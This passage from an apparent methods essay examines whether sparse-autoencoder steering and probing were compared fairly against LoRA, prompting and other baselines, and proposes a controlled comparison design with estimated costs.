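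The SAE also had more tuning than LoRA under any of the meanings of equal tuning discussed earlier. For each concept, researchers tried 20 strengths for the SAE on 15 instructions and kept the best, which took 300 rated responses. They did not tune LoRA for individual concepts, and its training settings came from ten concepts in another study. They could have tuned a strength for LoRA too, because its trained weight change can be multiplied by any factor.

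The SAEs had a further advantage in the choice of concepts. Each SAE has about 131,000 features, so 1,000 tags would give 131 million possible pairs, of which the method keeps the 50 that fit best. The test therefore uses tags for which the SAE is known to have a good feature. Holding out a layer does not remove this advantage, because the method selects pairs afresh at every layer.

The comparison with prompting avoids most of these problems, since Jørgensen and Hansen reran prompting on the same tags and instructions. On the concept rating alone, most of the gap between the two methods disappeared. The SAE fell further behind on the other ratings. When asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model with an amplified "China" feature wrote a guide to Beijing. It got 2 for the concept and 0 for the instruction, so 0 overall. The concept results support their claim that the new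 labels describe what the features do, which matters more to people who want to understand a model than to people who want to control one. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage to the model and don't recommend it for production.

The judge adds some noise to the scores. With a "Spain" feature, the model answered a coding request with a comment in Spanish, and the judge gave the response 0 for the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen found several such cases and ran a small trial with students, who rated some responses more generously than the judge but showed no clear bias towards either method.

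### Stronger baselines in probing

A similar dispute over probing came closer to an answer because the researchers kept improving the baselines. Ordinary probes classify text, for instance as true or false, from a model's activations, while SAE probes use SAE features. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) expected SAE probes to do best in difficult conditions, where a ready-made list of concepts should be a helpful prior. They tested the probes with scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. Their 113 datasets later became the sae-probes tasks, which did best in the audit of SAE metrics.

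SAE probes did win on some datasets, which would be expected even if they had no advantage. If one SAE probe and five baseline methods were equally good, the SAE probe would come first on about 19 of 113 datasets by chance.

Kantamneni and colleagues therefore asked whether SAE probes are worth adding to the methods a practitioner already has. For each dataset, they took a pool of standard classifiers, chose the one with the best score on validation data, and recorded its score on test data. Then they added SAE probes to the pool and repeated the procedure. Adding a method cannot lower the best validation score, but it improves the test score only if an SAE probe is chosen and also does better on the test data. They found no consistent improvement.

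They also followed up on three apparent advantages of SAE features: finding spurious correlations, spotting badly labelled datasets, and classifying text from all of its tokens instead of just the last one. In each case, they built a simple method without an SAE for the same job and got similar results. The last case is the clearest example of an unfair baseline, because a probe that sees every token has more information than one that sees only the last, whether or not it uses an SAE.

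This result doesn't settle the steering dispute, because detecting a concept and producing it are different tasks. Results also differed by task in the experiments with partly frozen SAEs, where one control came closest to a trained SAE on sparse probing and another matched it on causal editing. But the pool would work for steering too. For each concept, a researcher could use some instructions to choose between LoRA, prompting and an SAE, then score the chosen method on other instructions. None of the four steering papers reports such a test.

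### Who tuned what

| Study and method | What the researchers chose | Data used for the choice | Information about the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, prompting | nothing | none | the label |
| Wu and colleagues, LoRA | training settings | 10 concepts | 72 examples with the concept |
| Wu and colleagues, ReFT-r1 | training settings; 1 of 14 strengths | 10 concepts; 5 instructions per concept | 144 examples |
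| Wu and colleagues, DiffMean | 1 of 14 strengths | 5 instructions per concept | 144 examples |
| Wu and colleagues, SAE | 1 of 14 strengths | 5 instructions per concept | a feature with that label |
| Arad and colleagues, SAE | 1 of 14 strengths; which concepts to keep | 5 instructions per concept; output scores | a feature with that label |
| Wang and colleagues, SAE | 1 of 6 strengths; which set of features to keep | 5 instructions per concept; steering scores | a feature with that label |
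| Jørgensen and Hansen, SAE | 1 of 20 strengths; labelling settings; which pairs of feature and tag to keep | 15 instructions per concept; layer 32 and 7 forums; tagged posts | at least 50 tagged posts |
| Jørgensen and Hansen, prompting | nothing | none | the tag |

Comparing an SAE and LoRA on the same concepts, with the same examples and the same search, would settle the dispute. Someone who hasn't looked at the SAE would draw up the list of concepts, and both methods would be tested on all of them. Both would get the 144 examples and, for each concept, 20 candidates to try on the same tuning instructions. For the SAE, these could be five features at four strengths each, with the features chosen by how well they detect the concept in the examples and by their output score. For LoRA, they could be 20 multiples of the trained weight change. The comparison could also include prompting, with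 20 different prompts, and DiffMean, with 20 strengths. One judge would rate the chosen candidates on new instructions, and the ratings would be averaged in the same order for every method.

With 200 concepts, and a standard deviation of 0.5 for the difference between the two methods on a single concept, the average difference would have a standard error of 0.035, which is small enough to detect a gap of 0.1. Wang and colleagues tested 100 concepts at six strengths on Gemma-2-9B, which took 23 hours on two graphics processors and cost about $5 in judge fees. At that rate, 200 concepts with 20 candidates each would cost about $33 and take a little over six days per method, plus the time to train LoRA. If the SAE matched LoRA under these conditions, its poor results in the original study would mostly reflect how people had picked its features. If it still fell well behind, better feature selection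 would not be enough to close the gap.
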